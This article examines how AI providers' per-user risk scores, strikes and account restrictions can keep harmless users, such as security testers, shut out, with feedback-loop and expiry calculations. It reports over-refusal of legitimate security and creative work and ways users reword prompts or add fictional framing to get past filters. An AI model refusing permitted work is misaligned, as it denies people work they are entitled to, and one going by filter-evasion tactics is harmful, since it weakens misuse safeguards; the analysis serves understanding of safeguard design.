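# How per-user risk scores in AI assistants can keep harmless users shut out

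## What are per-user risk scores, and which AI assistants keep them?

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex) and Anthropic (Claude and the coding agent Claude Code), scan requests and answers for signs that somebody wants help with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an act of violence. Most of this scanning deals with one request at a time. Some companies also keep a per-user risk score, a record that grows when a scan finds something suspicious in a user's requests or answers. It can slow, weaken or block that user's later answers, even to requests that would look innocent from anyone else. A company can use the score to catch people who spread their misuse over weeks. But a mistaken entry stays with a harmless person from one request to the next, and somebody who gets fewer answers has fewer chances to show that the entry was wrong.

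Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to break into its network before criminals do. This example follows the rules for GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI set out on a help page in June 2026. On Monday she has Codex look for weaknesses in the hospital's login server. By Tuesday her account shows a high volume of recent requests that OpenAI's automated systems class as potentially risky. An extra check can then run on everything she sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including a request to tidy up the holiday rota. Answers take longer, and some are replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". On Thursday her job takes her back to the login server, and the new requests can extend the period of extra checks.

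A *flag* is an automated signal that a request or an answer may be misuse; she was flagged several times on Monday. Her *risk score* is any estimate or count that the provider stores as a result, tied to one user or account, to indicate how likely that user is to misuse the assistant. It can be a number between 0 and 1 or a tally of strikes. The *threshold* is the score above which the provider imposes a *restriction*, which can be extra checks, a weaker model, a refusal, a suspension or a ban.

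Since she means no harm, she is a *false positive*, a harmless user (or request) that the provider treats as dangerous. How many of the flagged users are like her depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all users who intend misuse. Counting them also requires a *label* for each case, a record of whether the user or request was actually harmful. Software can flag users with little effort, but someone has to investigate each case to label it.

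In real cases, we rarely know for certain whether a blocked user was harmless. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, collected reports from people who had used AI agents to reverse-engineer the software in their own gadgets. One of them, who posts as log4j and had worked on Samsung televisions with Codex, reported that OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". Others reported warnings or restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". His reply comes close to admitting false positives, but it is one engineer's post about the whole group and doesn't establish whether any particular block was a mistake. The VPNLab editorial team, in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), traced the first ban reports to 12 October and noted that OpenAI had not said how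 many accounts were affected or whether their owners would get them back.

### One request or the whole account

Claude Code users had milder trouble with the same kind of work that autumn. When a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks a request to one of the newer Claude models as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code reruns the request on an older model, Opus 4.8, as Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*. The session stays on that model until the user switches back with a command. Anthropic's documentation warns that security work will often trigger this at the first request, and adds: "This is expected routing for these domains, not an account flag."

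A judgement of this kind can be just as wrong as a ban. The classifier has only the task to go on, as Cornelißen pointed out, and cannot tell whether the person owns the device. But the user can switch back or start a new session, and the error doesn't affect a request made next week. With a risk score, the error carries over, so a request about a login server can count against a later one about a holiday rota.

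On its June 2026 help page, OpenAI gave two possible reasons for an extra check: the content of the current request or answer, or the account's recent history. Users could not tell from the on-screen notice which reason applied. Rewording the request might help with the first but would do nothing about the second.

### The case for keeping a record

The main reason to keep a record of each user is that serious misuse tends to happen in small steps over a long time. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, OpenAI concluded that the gravest cyber risks should be judged by whole campaigns rather than single acts. These campaigns are sustained efforts at espionage, coercion or disruption that combine many skills. An attacker might ask for a network scan on Monday, an explanation of a known flaw on Wednesday and a login script on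 Friday. A system administrator might ask for any of these, and the requests begin to look like an attack only when all three are taken together and share a target.

A single request can leave the user's intent unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or a thief who plans to exploit it. Even a good classifier can't tell which from the words alone. It needs more evidence, and the provider already has the user's other requests.

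The same problem arises, more painfully, with violence and self-harm. OpenAI argued in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that some dangers become clear only over time, when messages that seem harmless one by one form a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Someone may describe a grievance against a colleague in one conversation and, a week later, ask in another about that colleague's working hours. An assistant that treats each conversation as the first will answer that question because it has no record of the grievance.

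Probably the strongest argument for keeping records is that they can also help harmless users. A provider without records has to judge every ambiguous request on its text alone, so it must either help some attackers or turn away many defenders. Records let it answer most ambiguous requests and be suspicious only of accounts that make many of them. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave all logged-in users the model's cyber abilities by default, and only people who frequently used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them.

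Flags that are weak evidence individually can add up to strong evidence of misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 10,000 intends misuse, and that a misuser's request is twice as likely to raise a flag as a harmless user's. One flag doubles the odds that a user intends misuse, but only to about 2 in 10,000, which is too low to justify any action. If the flags are independent of one another, each further flag doubles the odds again. Ten flags multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability of misuse to about 9 percent, and twenty flags raise it to about 99 percent. These figures leave out the requests that raised no flag, which would lower the probability.

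The hospital tester's twenty flags are not independent, because they all result from her job. To anyone who knows that she breaks into networks for a living, the second flag adds almost no evidence about her intentions and the twentieth adds none. A provider that doesn't know this, and multiplies the flags together as if they were independent, will become more and more certain of something false. OpenAI recognised at least the practical side of this problem when it called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". It expected its monitoring to flag some important and valuable uses, so on the same day it opened a trusted access programme (relaxed restrictions for users who prove their identity or purpose).

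### Strikes and rerouting in Codex, February 2026

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also has the most detailed public description of how flags turn into a record. A fast classifier picks out everything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compares this material with a list of categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could conceivably help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated searches for vulnerabilities. Harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware on other people's systems, go beyond dual use. The monitor looks for high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and lets low-risk material through.

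OpenAI could use the monitor's output to block an answer or send some of the traffic to a less capable model. It also used strikes to track "aggregate risk over time for each account". Flagged sessions received a deeper automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, a human review, to judge how much harm the account could do and what its owner seemed to intend. The company could then warn the user, cut the account off from the most advanced cyber abilities, suspend it or ban it. The card gives no number of strikes for any of these steps.

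Users noticed within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber reported that Codex had become much slower and begun to feel different on the afternoon of 12 February. The subscriber turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the responding model instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The switch happened again after the subscriber had gone through OpenAI's identity check.

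The log is good evidence that a weaker model had been substituted, but not of the reason. Evidence of the reason comes from the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's community forum, where a user pasted what reads like a notice from the company. According to this text, people could regain the model by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex for users rerouted because of cybersecurity checks. If the notice is genuine, OpenAI began rerouting people before it had a reliable way to tell them. The forum user complained of "false triggers", and others at the time attributed part of the problem to a bug that had flagged the wrong accounts and that OpenAI soon fixed. Users flagged by such a bug would be false positives, because nothing they had typed caused the flag.

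Two months later, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post from April 2026, gave a clearer outsider's account of the restriction. It distinguished rerouting one suspicious request from restricting an account. Under an account restriction, repeated flags sent all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction lapsed. The post also listed complaints that users had filed with OpenAI. One user had been rearranging the interface of an ordinary program, another had been preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third had been working on a video downloader that used the developer's own browser cookies. These are the users' own accounts of what they were doing. The list is useful for showing what sort of innocent work can trip the monitor, but it can't show how often that happens, because satisfied users don't file complaints.

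### Extra checks on every request, June 2026

For GPT-5.6, the model family that followed in the summer, OpenAI described a milder but broader restriction, the one that affected the hospital's tester. If an account had recently made a high volume of cyber or biology requests that automated systems judged potentially risky, the whole account could be placed under extra checks. While these lasted, they could run on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, whatever the subject. Answers that passed were delayed, and those that failed were withheld.

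OpenAI stressed that a notice about these checks did not by itself mean that the user had broken any rule. Users who did not want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use the extra check. After the complaints in February, OpenAI promised not to use this control to switch models silently. In practice, impatient users still ended up with much the same result as in February, because the quick answer came from the weaker model.

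Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the record was to cover both ChatGPT and Codex, so a week of security work in one could slow down a conversation in the other. The checks lasted until recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period had run out. New risky activity could extend that period. This was a short inconvenience for someone flagged once by accident, but someone whose work raises flags every day would keep extending the period, and the reliable way to end the checks would be to stop that work. Clicking the thumbs-down button would send OpenAI feedback but would not immediately lift the checks.

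Around the end of July, OpenAI rewrote the page. The new version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes only an automated check on a request. It omits all the passages about accounts, which covered the second reason for a check, the extension of the period, and the record that ChatGPT and Codex share. OpenAI did not say whether it had ended the account-level checks or only stopped describing them. The bans and warnings that Codex users reported in October and November show that OpenAI still treated some accounts as suspicious after the rewrite, but they don't show whether a flagged user today still faces a check on every request.

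### Safety identifiers

Many people use OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account. They use a tutoring app or a customer service chatbot whose developer sends their questions to OpenAI through its API, the interface for software developers. An app's questions all arrive under the developer's account, so one abusive user among thousands could cause everyone else to lose access.

OpenAI's remedy is the *safety identifier*, a string of characters that the developer attaches to each request and that stays the same for the same person. OpenAI asks developers to use a scrambled ("hashed") version of a username or email address, so that it can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. OpenAI recommends identifiers partly because they make it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt service for the whole organisation. This benefits harmless users, but each of them now has a record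 with a company they may not know they are dealing with.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* said the company could temporarily revoke access to its models with high cyber abilities when suspicious activity exceeded "defined thresholds", which it did not give. If the developer sent user identifiers, OpenAI could revoke access for one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it could revoke access for the entire organisation. A developer who objected could ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ended. OpenAI conceded that it was still calibrating these systems and that they would occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

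The thresholds also apply to organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, and OpenAI can block individual requests from them as well. OpenAI must therefore keep some kind of count even where it has agreed not to keep the text. A user who wanted to contest that count might find that OpenAI no longer has the conversations behind it.

The penalties are stricter for biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops its access to the model. In the cyber rules, by contrast, seven days is the length of the restriction itself. For an individual user, OpenAI first delays the answer so that it can check it before any of it appears. After what it considers a high-confidence violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and all later requests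 with that identifier fail. It also asks developers to make sure that a blocked user cannot simply open a new account. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so it has no way to reverse a mistaken block, even though it admits elsewhere that the monitoring makes mistakes.

### Notes about earlier conversations

A provider can also record suspicion in words. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about something in an earlier conversation that may bear on a serious danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then calm the conversation down, withhold details or point the user towards help. OpenAI keeps them "for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. They cover suicide,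 self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

A note has the same effect as a score, since it lets an earlier conversation affect later answers. Calling it a score stretches the word a little, because a note isn't a number.

OpenAI published more test results for these notes than any provider has for its strikes or thresholds. It wrote conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the danger emerged across several conversations, the safe responses of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, the same round of updates improved safe responses by 16 percent for harm to others and 50 percent for suicide and self-harm.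 OpenAI gave no starting levels, so it is unclear whether a 52 percent improvement means a rise from 20 percent to about 30 or from 60 to about 91. Still, gains of this size support the argument that a pattern across conversations contains information that no single conversation does.

How the summaries affect harmless users is less clear. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more here, because a relevant but false summary can make a harmless user look dangerous. OpenAI also compared ordinary chats with and without summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference between them. That is reassuring about the average chat, but nearly all ordinary chats come from people who will never have a summary written about them. OpenAI reported no results for the people at risk,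 who are those with mistaken summaries, such as a crime novelist who spent an evening working out a convincing murder for a book.

### Scores for the customer to act on

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and there it offers business customers something that deserves the name of score without any stretching. In March 2024, Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, outlined the calculation for Microsoft. Several classifiers and language models annotate a user's requests for each category of harm, and the abuse score is a weighted combination of all the annotations. In symbols, if *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the annotations for one user and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights, then the score is

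*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Microsoft's post doesn't give the weights, but it mentions two ways of turning scores into a list of "potentially abusive" users: take everyone above a threshold, or take the top *N*. A threshold list can be empty in a quiet month, but a top-*N* list always contains *N* names, so even if every user behaves well, it will include the people who came closest to misbehaving.

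As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation described a score from 0 to 1, reported with its trend over a chosen period, the evaluation date, and the number and share of abusive requests in each category. The filters behind the score cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. To use the feature, customers must send an ID for each user and set up their own database for the results. Customers are therefore responsible for how long they keep the scores, and Microsoft gave no expiry date.

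Microsoft does not restrict anyone based on this score. It advises the customer to combine the score with other information to check whether the user is "truly abusive" before slowing down or suspending the account. This is sound advice, but customers don't have to follow it. A small company with many flagged users and nobody to investigate them will be tempted to act on the score alone.

Anthropic's detection models flag content that seems to break its rules, and a filter may then block the answer. Its closest equivalent to a per-user risk score is its "enhanced safety filters", which make detection more sensitive. Anthropic may apply them temporarily to users who repeatedly violate the rules, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations. A borderline request that would pass from a new account may therefore fail from an account with these filters, and the failure may then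 look like another violation. In 2025, Anthropic gave companies that build on Claude advice similar to Microsoft's and OpenAI's. They can pass on hashed user IDs, which help Anthropic locate violations more precisely, and they should warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly violate the rules. Anthropic also enforces its rules directly against whole accounts, including by banning them, as it reports in *System Trust and Reporting*.

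### How long the records last, and what the providers do not publish

As the providers describe them, most of the documented systems keep counters and notes that expire, rather than a lifelong rating of each user. The GPT-5.6 checks were temporary, though they could be extended. The API's cyber rules set a period of seven days. Safety summaries and Anthropic's enhanced filters also lapse, after periods that the companies do not specify.

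The exceptions include blocked safety identifiers, which stay blocked, and bans, which last unless an appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists "past or repeat violations" among the factors that decide how the company responds to a new one, and sets no limit on how far back the company will look. OpenAI can therefore still consider a past violation after the restriction for it has ended.

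These companies keep their thresholds and formulas secret, apart from Microsoft's outline of its formula. This is reasonable, because an attacker who knew that the eleventh flag in a week triggered a restriction would stop at ten. Error rates would help an attacker very little, yet none of these companies has published the share of its restricted users who turned out to be harmless.

The closest thing to such a figure comes from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand, and reported the monitor's precision, meaning the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Precision was 37.1 percent for users' prompts and 24.1 percent for the model's answers, so most of the flagged items should have been let through. OpenAI had deliberately filled the test with hard cases, including borderline ones and jailbreaks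 (tricks for getting round the safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Everyday requests are easier to judge, but far fewer of them are attacks, so precision on them could be higher or lower. The figures also cover single items, while an account needs several flags before anything happens to it. How often users are wrongly restricted therefore depends on thresholds that outsiders can't see. OpenAI did say that it preferred to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interfere with low-risk use.

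The providers have also said very little about whether a refused request counts towards the score. Microsoft comes closest, because its list consists of users whose behaviour has led to blocked content, so a block does count against the user there. In June 2026 OpenAI counted recent requests that its systems identified as potentially risky. That description could cover refused requests as well as answered ones, but OpenAI never said whether it did. If refused requests do count, a refusal caused by a high score helps keep that score high.

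## How can a refusal keep a user's score high?

Suppose the hospital's security tester asks Codex to explain a weakness in the login server and gets a refusal. She never makes her natural next request, for help repairing it, so OpenAI doesn't see the best evidence that she is a defender. OpenAI may also add the blocked request to her record. She may reword the question and try again, as an attacker would, or take her work to another assistant. If OpenAI later trains its classifiers on records like hers, they may start to flag other security testers too. Each of these effects could create a *feedback loop*, in which a provider's decisions shape the data it uses for later decisions.

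Counting blocked requests is the only one of these mechanisms that a provider, Microsoft, describes in its own documentation. Researchers have seen people reword refused requests and switch assistants, but no provider has said that it raises a user's score for rewording. The effects of the missing follow-up and of retraining are inferences from how such systems work.

### The follow-up that never arrives

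Denrell and March (2001) described the effect of missing follow-up before AI assistants existed. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* calls it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. The paper offers it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk. When people avoid whatever went badly, they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. For example, someone who gets a bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and never finds out that the meal was unusually bad, while someone who gets a lucky meal at a bad restaurant goes back and soon learns that the food is usually worse.

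A provider that refuses requests from suspicious users is in the same position as the diner. If it mistakenly trusts an attacker, it keeps answering, and the attacker's later requests may expose the mistake. But if it mistakenly distrusts a harmless user, it stops answering and learns nothing more. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who use an option less when they think it is bad, but don't avoid it entirely. This is closer to most restricted users' experience, since they still make some use of a slow or weakened assistant.

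An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. An assistant has 100,000 users, of whom 1 percent, or 1,000, are malicious. The provider restricts anyone whose probability of being malicious is above 5 percent. In their first exchange (one request and its answer), 5 percent of the harmless users and 30 percent of the malicious ones do something that looks suspicious. That makes 4,950 harmless people and 300 malicious ones. The provider can't tell them apart, so each gets the same score, which is the malicious share of the group:

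300 / (4,950 + 300) = 5.7 percent.

The score was 1 percent before the exchange and is now above the threshold, so the provider restricts all 5,250 people.

Now suppose the provider answers one more request from each of them before it acts, and the same rates apply again. About 4,703 of the harmless people and 210 of the malicious ones will have a clean second exchange. Their score falls to 4.3 percent, and the provider restricts none of them. It still restricts about 247 harmless people and 90 malicious ones, whose second exchange also looked suspicious.

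If the provider refuses instead, the second exchange doesn't happen and the score stays at 5.7 percent. All 4,950 harmless people remain restricted, although one more ordinary request would have freed 95 percent of them. The score is the right probability given what the provider knows, but refusing stops the provider from learning more.

The extra answer also goes to the 300 malicious people, and 210 of them then escape the restriction, or one for every 22 harmless people released. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the malicious people could do with the answers. The example also overstates the tester's chances, because it treats a person's exchanges as independent, but hers all come from the same job.

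Some scores can fall without harmless follow-ups. The extra checks that OpenAI described in June 2026 depended on the number of recent requests that looked risky. Ordinary requests don't lower a count like that, so sending fewer of them doesn't keep it high. If a user stops sending requests altogether, the count will fall as her old ones stop being recent.

A share, such as the proportion of abusive requests in Microsoft's reports, can rise when a user sends fewer harmless requests. A user with five flagged requests out of 100 has a share of 5 percent. If refusals put her off using the assistant for everyday tasks, and next month she sends only 20 requests, five of them flagged, her share rises to 25 percent even though her riskier work hasn't changed.

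The missing follow-ups could also matter when a provider looks at a case more closely, as OpenAI did with flagged Codex sessions. A session that ends in a refusal contains the question about the weakness but not the repair that would have explained why the user asked.

### When the block goes on the record

On Microsoft's list of potentially abusive users, a blocked request can count against its sender even if the user got no answer, because the analysis starts from the requests users send, Qiyang explained. Microsoft also monitors its business customers with a separate system, which, according to Microsoft, takes into account how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and the model's answers, and how severe it is.

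A refusal can keep a user's score high if blocked requests count toward the score and a high score makes blocks more likely. Some new blocks then happen only because of earlier ones. Counting blocked requests is still reasonable, because a request for malware is evidence about the person who sent it whether or not the model complied, and a provider that ignored blocked requests would let attackers keep trying without raising their scores. If the filter would have blocked the same request from anyone, the block reflects something the user did, and counting it does not create a loop.

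Microsoft's documentation describes half of such a loop, in which blocks put people on the list. Being on the list leads to more blocks only if the business customer decides to act on it. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes the other half, in which repeat violators face more sensitive filters. If everything these filters catch counts as a violation, a user could remain under them for requests that would have been fine a month earlier. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts everything they catch, but it says that its filters can make mistakes.

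### Rewording a refused request

People often respond to a refusal by trying again. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) is a study of queer artists who used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a series of workshops. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts. The artists submitted 325 of their prompts more than once, and these made up more than 70 percent of all attempts. One artist requested the same painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx three times because the filter had rejected the first two attempts. Another found that DALL-E 3 rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", and used that wording to build an image critical of the police.

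Some of the repeats may have been attempts to get a better picture, and many of the artists enjoyed trying to break the models, so these figures probably overstate how persistent most people are. But the study shows that people can deliberately evade a filter without intending harm, as these artists did.

People who aren't trying to jailbreak a model also repeat or reword prompts it has refused. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" and kept rejecting them over several attempts. The researchers overcame some models' refusals by repeating the prompt. For others, they had to add that the content was fictitious, which is also a common way to begin a jailbreak.

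*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a milder case. A student asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer such a question and got a usable outline. The refusal took up two turns. Other students in the study did not reword their requests.

This sort of persistence can look like an attack to monitoring software. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that a model has already denied, and treats close similarity among them as a strong sign of a jailbreak attempt. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proposes a conversation risk score that adds points for persistence to the score of the riskiest message. The score isn't a weighted average because an average can never be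 higher than its largest component, so twenty mildly risky messages would score no higher than one.

In a test on 10,654 conversations, the rule caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20 percent of the harmless conversations. But it scores conversations, not people, and neither paper shows that a provider uses such a rule for whole accounts.

If a provider counted near-duplicates of refused requests against users, following its own advice could raise their scores. In June 2026, OpenAI told users whose permitted requests were blocked to try again with a narrower scope and leave out unnecessary exploit details. Anthropic advised developers who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to have their software automatically retry blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4. Following either piece of advice produces near-duplicates of refused requests.

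Explaining that a request is legitimate may not help the user. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them. The refusal rate was 21.8 percent when students mentioned that they were authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent for the other requests.

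Students might have mentioned their authority mainly when they were asking for something risky, which would explain the difference. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary may accept a request it

 refused the first time. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the reported rates imply that only about 6 percent of the requests contained such a statement. Newer models may also handle these statements better. Still, a model that has seen many attackers claim to be security researchers could well treat real researchers as suspect.

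Suppose that, among the 5,250 people whose score was frozen at 5.7 percent, 40 percent of the harmless ones and 60 percent of the malicious ones reword their refused request. The table compares how suspicious the rewording should make the provider with what the provider could have seen if it had answered.

| What happens after the first suspicious exchange | Harmless people | Malicious people | Correct score |
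|---|---|---|---|
| Provider answers, second exchange is clean | 4,703 | 210 | 4.3% |
| Provider answers, second exchange is suspicious | 247 | 90 | 26.7% |
| Provider refuses, user rewords the request | 1,980 | 180 | 8.3% |
| Provider refuses, user does not reword it | 2,970 | 120 | 3.9% |

Malicious users are six times as likely as harmless ones to have a suspicious exchange, but only one and a half times as likely to reword a refused request. Rewording should therefore raise the score from 5.7 to 8.3 percent. A provider that counts it as an ordinary suspicious exchange will wrongly raise the score to 26.7 percent by using the ratio of six. If the provider starts answering again, the user will need seven clean exchanges to get below the threshold from 26.7 percent, compared with two from 8.3 percent.

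Even 8.3 percent may be too high. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate an assistant's responses to requests that came with either a harmless or a malicious motive. Across 3,840 ratings, the motive made almost no difference to how people felt about the response. If motive also makes no difference to what users do next, harmless and malicious users would reword their requests at the same rate, and rewording should leave the score at 5.7 percent. This is only weak evidence, because the participants were playing a part and the study recorded their reactions rather than their next requests. Providers could measure the real rates from their logs, at least for users whose intentions they have investigated.

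### Giving up

The last row of the table shows that, in this example, people who accept a refusal and don't reword the request are less likely to be malicious than the group as a whole. Their correct score is 3.9 percent, which is below the threshold, so the provider ought to release them. But a provider that revises scores only when a new request arrives will leave them at 5.7 percent.

There is little evidence on how many people give up. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who had used AI assistants for mental health support, along with ten mental health professionals. One user came to see the refusals as justified. Another understood the reason but was left feeling that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, so any harmless requests that person made afterwards went to Google instead of OpenAI.

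A refusal can also lead people to keep using an assistant but tell it less. One user told Tang and colleagues that a refusal had made a conversation feel watched, and that he no longer knew what the company would do with the information. A clinician said that when she has to report that a client may be suicidal, some clients decide to tell her nothing more. An assistant that provokes the same reaction will have less information when it next has to judge what a user wants. Six volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is.

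Larger experiments have more often measured whether refusals annoy people than whether they make people leave. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an assistant that refused never, rarely or often. On average, they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. A restricted user probably gets frequent refusals, so better explanations may do little to keep her. However, these refusals were about missing or conflicting information, and people may react differently when an assistant seems to accuse them of something.

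Zheng and colleagues found that a general answer without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Such partial answers may also make people more willing to continue, which would give the provider more of the exchanges that could correct a mistaken score.

*RAW* (2026) notes that nobody had measured at scale whether refusals drive people away, and proposes a way to do it from ordinary chat logs. Because an AI model's output is partly random, it may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. If the two requests also have the same risk rating, chance largely decides who is refused, and an analyst can compare what the two people do next. Per-user risk scores would complicate this comparison because refusals would also depend on each person's history. The analyst would then have to compare people with similar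 scores.

### Training on past refusals

Retraining could spread these effects from the person who was refused to other users. Suppose a provider trains a new classifier on last year's flagged conversations. The conversations in which the model answered show what happened next, while those in which it refused end at the suspicious request. If the provider labels the refused requests as harmful, the new classifier will learn to flag requests like the tester's, even from people with clean records. If the provider leaves them out, the new classifier will learn only from people the old one rated as low risk, which causes other problems.

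This is a familiar risk in machine learning. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classified the feedback loops that can amplify a system's biases over time. A recent proposal for saving computing power has a similar structure. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, recommended using a low-compute model to predict which tasks are worth doing, running only those on a high-compute model, and retraining the first model on the results. A rejected task produces no result, so the first model can't learn from a mistaken rejection. They acknowledged that such a filter can't replace exploration when its predictions are uncertain.

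The providers' public documents don't say that they train their misuse classifiers on their own refusals, so this is the most speculative part of the argument. Providers also seem to correct some wrongful flags. Anthropic asks people to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help it reduce false positives. The experts who labelled OpenAI's test examples for Codex could call a request harmless even if the monitor had flagged it. Campbell and colleagues want developers to go further and train models on examples of unjustified refusals. User reports help only with the mistakes people report, and someone who has moved to another assistant has little reason to report one.

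### How expiry changes the wait

Most of the documented restrictions expire, so even a frozen score need not last. But the wait depends a great deal on whether the user has to earn the release. Suppose that a restriction ends only after seven clean days in a row, and that any flag sets the count back to zero. Let *p* be the chance of a flag on any given day and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of a clean day. To complete a run of *n* clean days, a user must first complete *n* − 1 and then have one more clean day. If that day brings a flag, she starts again. The average wait *E*ₙ therefore satisfies

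*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ,

and, starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*E*ₙ = (1/*q*ⁿ − 1) / *p*.

If a user must go seven days in a row without a flag, someone who raises a flag on 2 percent of days waits 7.6 days on average, barely longer than the minimum. Someone who raises one on 20 percent of days waits 18.8 days on average, and at 50 percent the average is 254 days. If the tester's work raised a flag every weekday, she would have to wait until her next week off.

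*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, a 2007 paper by Margaret Meyer and Jeffrey Zwiebel, presents an economic model with a similar reset. A decision-maker accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance adds to a stock of information that makes later judgements more precise, and each rejection returns that stock to its starting level. A run of clean days can be lost in the same way, since six good days count for nothing if the seventh brings a flag.

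These waits don't include the effect of the restriction itself. Suppose the normal filter would flag a harmless person on 2 percent of days, but the restriction brings a more sensitive filter that flags the same behaviour on 20 percent of days. The restriction then lengthens the average wait from 7.6 to 18.8 days. Rewording a refused request could also lengthen the wait if each new attempt counted as a flag.

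Refusals can't prolong a restriction that always ends after seven days, whether the user rewords the refused requests or stops sending them. The tester might be restricted again within a week because her job keeps producing flags, but that would be a repeat of the original mistake, not a result of the earlier refusals. The drawback is that an attacker can also wait out the seven days.

Evidence from outside the assistant can also break the loop, because it doesn't depend on the provider answering the user's requests. Suppose that, among people with a score of 5.7 percent, harmless ones are ten times as likely as malicious ones to be able to provide a signed contract from a client. Providing one would then lower the score to 0.6 percent, and the hospital's tester could send hers in even while Codex was refusing all her requests.

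## Why do data on answered users not reveal the wrongly refused?

The hospital's tester can send in her contract, but many harmless people under a restriction have no similar document, so the provider would have to find them itself. Its records of the users it answered are a poor guide to the people it refused, even if it investigates enough of the answered users to learn which kinds of requests come from harmless people. Courts and banks have the same problem.

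### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A judge finds out whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Lenders face it too, since they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they make the loan.

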